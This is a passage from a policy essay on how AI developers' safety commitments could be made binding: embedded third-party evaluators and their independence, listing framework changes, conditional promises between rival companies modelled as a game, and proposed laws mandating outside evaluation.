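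A critical review doesn't block anything either. The trustees can ask for an opinion, but Anthropic can disregard it except in the marginal risk cases that need the trustees' approval. The trustees would be more useful to the redrafted clause if they appointed the reviewer and only they could dismiss the reviewer. Anthropic's board could still take that power away by amendment, so the 90-day delay would have to apply to such an amendment too.

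Anthropic also has the most familiar arrangement, an auditor that the company chooses and pays. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test its models and safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. By mid-October, Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, with more limited access.

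Accenture's independence is doubtful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a partnership to sell AI to businesses, with a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Claude. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on the minimum requirements for independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. It may well meet the second, but a firm that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to favor welcome findings even if its payment doesn't depend on them.

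Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool, but for now it is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. A large firm can supply many more people than a small nonprofit. Its commercial ties may not matter much when it is checking whether staff ran a promised test, but they matter more when it has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

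Anthropic's yearly outside compliance review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a safety case without assessing whether the case was sound. Illinois's statutory audit requirements have much the same limit.

### Listing every change

The 90-day delay applies only to changes that weaken the commitment, so someone has to identify those changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu proposes that laws requiring developers to publish their frameworks should also require them to list each material change. Both California and the European Union regulate revisions, but neither requires such a list. A developer can therefore publish a good justification for its new framework without disclosing many of the changes.

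An adequate entry would name the commitment and give the direction of the change, for example "Weakened: we now discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six." General descriptions such as "sharpened our definitions" would no longer be enough. Zhu found that developers left fewer changes unidentified when they listed more separate items. The difference between lists and prose was only eight percentage points, which could easily be chance across eight revisions.

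A developer can do most of this with a redline, or marked-up copy. Software produces it in seconds and marks every change, so nobody can leave out the awkward ones.

A redline doesn't show which changes matter. When Google DeepMind removed the word "can" from its threshold for automated research, a redline would have shown one short word crossed out, and most readers would have passed over it. A redline also helps little after a complete rewrite, when nearly everything is marked. A list of changes, each marked as strengthening or weakening the commitment, covers both cases, but the developer writes the list and may call a weakening a clarification. Publishing the redline and the list together lets readers check one against the other.

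Readers also need the earlier versions of a commitment to verify what changed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones from its portal, so only people who kept copies can confirm that the changelog is accurate.

### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

Even a well-drafted commitment may lose a developer its market if competitors don't make the same one. Suppose two companies, A and B, have each trained a model and must choose between waiting for better safeguards and releasing now. The table gives invented values for how well each company does, where higher is better.

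| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by releasing. The same is true of B, so both release and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. If A promises unconditionally to wait, B releases and A gets nothing.

Suppose A signs a promise to wait that binds it only if B signs the same document. If B signs and both keep their word, each gets 3. If B refuses, A can release and gets 1, the same as if it hadn't signed. A can therefore gain two points by signing and lose none, and the same is true for B.

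The condition needs to be B's signature rather than B's conduct. If each company promises to wait "if the other waits", both can release on the same day without breaking their promises, because neither waited. A signature is public and can be given before either company has to hold back a model.

But a company that has signed will also want protection against a rival that cheats, and letting each company judge whether the other has cheated can ruin the arrangement. Suppose the document lets either company leave if it believes the other has broken the promise. A can then release, claim to have believed that B was cheating, and get 4. An honest mistake by A would harm B just as much. If *q* is the chance that A leaves while B is still waiting, B can expect 3 × (1 − *q*) from signing and keeping its word. That is worse than the 1 it would get without a deal once *q* is above two-thirds. B may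 leave even when *q* is well below that, because if it suspects that A is about to leave, it has a reason to leave first.

Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safeguards has this weakness because Anthropic judges whether all those competitors have good safeguards. A better clause would name the companies it covers and let an outsider with access to all of them report whether each had kept its promise. METR is a plausible candidate because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could answer yes or no without revealing trade secrets. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR's team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's embedded staff do not share what they learn even with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR would need both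 companies' permission to combine the two answers.

Conditional promises have other limits. A company that is far ahead may refuse to sign because it would prefer that everyone releases. If a third developer refuses to join, waiting becomes less attractive to the two that did. Competitors that agree to hold back products may face legal problems under competition law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

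### The case against tighter drafting

Strict rules can turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, because the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. A year later, Anthropic decided that those abilities didn't warrant the safeguards and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a rule about using 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its best performance in tests, since new research can make such methods obsolete. Had the company been unable to amend these rules, it would have spent money on the wrong precautions.

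This is a strong argument against fixing the tests and safeguards in advance. It is weaker against the redrafted clause, which leaves both to the reviewer and fixes only who decides, what happens in the meantime and how quickly the text can change. If the clause had contained a mistaken threshold, the developer could have replaced it after 90 days. But that is a long time in AI, and a model blocked for that long might have been useful for developing vaccines. An emergency exception would help, provided the reviewer, not the developer, declares the emergency.

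The more serious objection is that companies will promise less if they expect their promises to bind. Altman pledged employee-like access in a single post on X, but the agreements OpenAI eventually signed gave the assessors much less. Negotiating the terms made the company consider what it would have to reveal. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects something similar about Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another "for real".

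Whether a stricter promise is worth having then depends on how many companies refuse it. If ten developers pose equal risk and all accept a loose promise that cuts each one's risk by 10 percent, total risk falls by 10 percent. A strict promise that cuts each signatory's risk by 40 percent lowers the total by 8 percent if two sign and by 12 percent if three sign. The first to sign will probably be the most careful developers, whose risk was already lower, so the strict promise would need more than three signatories to reduce total risk more than the loose one.

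The comparison also assumes that the loose promise works as claimed. If developers can satisfy it without changing anything, its ten signatures achieve nothing and may make outsiders less vigilant. A company could offer the strict terms for one or two dangers it understands well, such as help with biological weapons, and describe the rest of its plans as intentions. It would promise less than most frameworks appear to now, but people could rely more on what it promised.

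A law could prevent developers from promising less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. The companies have begun to ask for similar requirements. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators, and Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation in November. Such a law would put every American developer under the same duty, so A and B would not have to trust each other's signatures.
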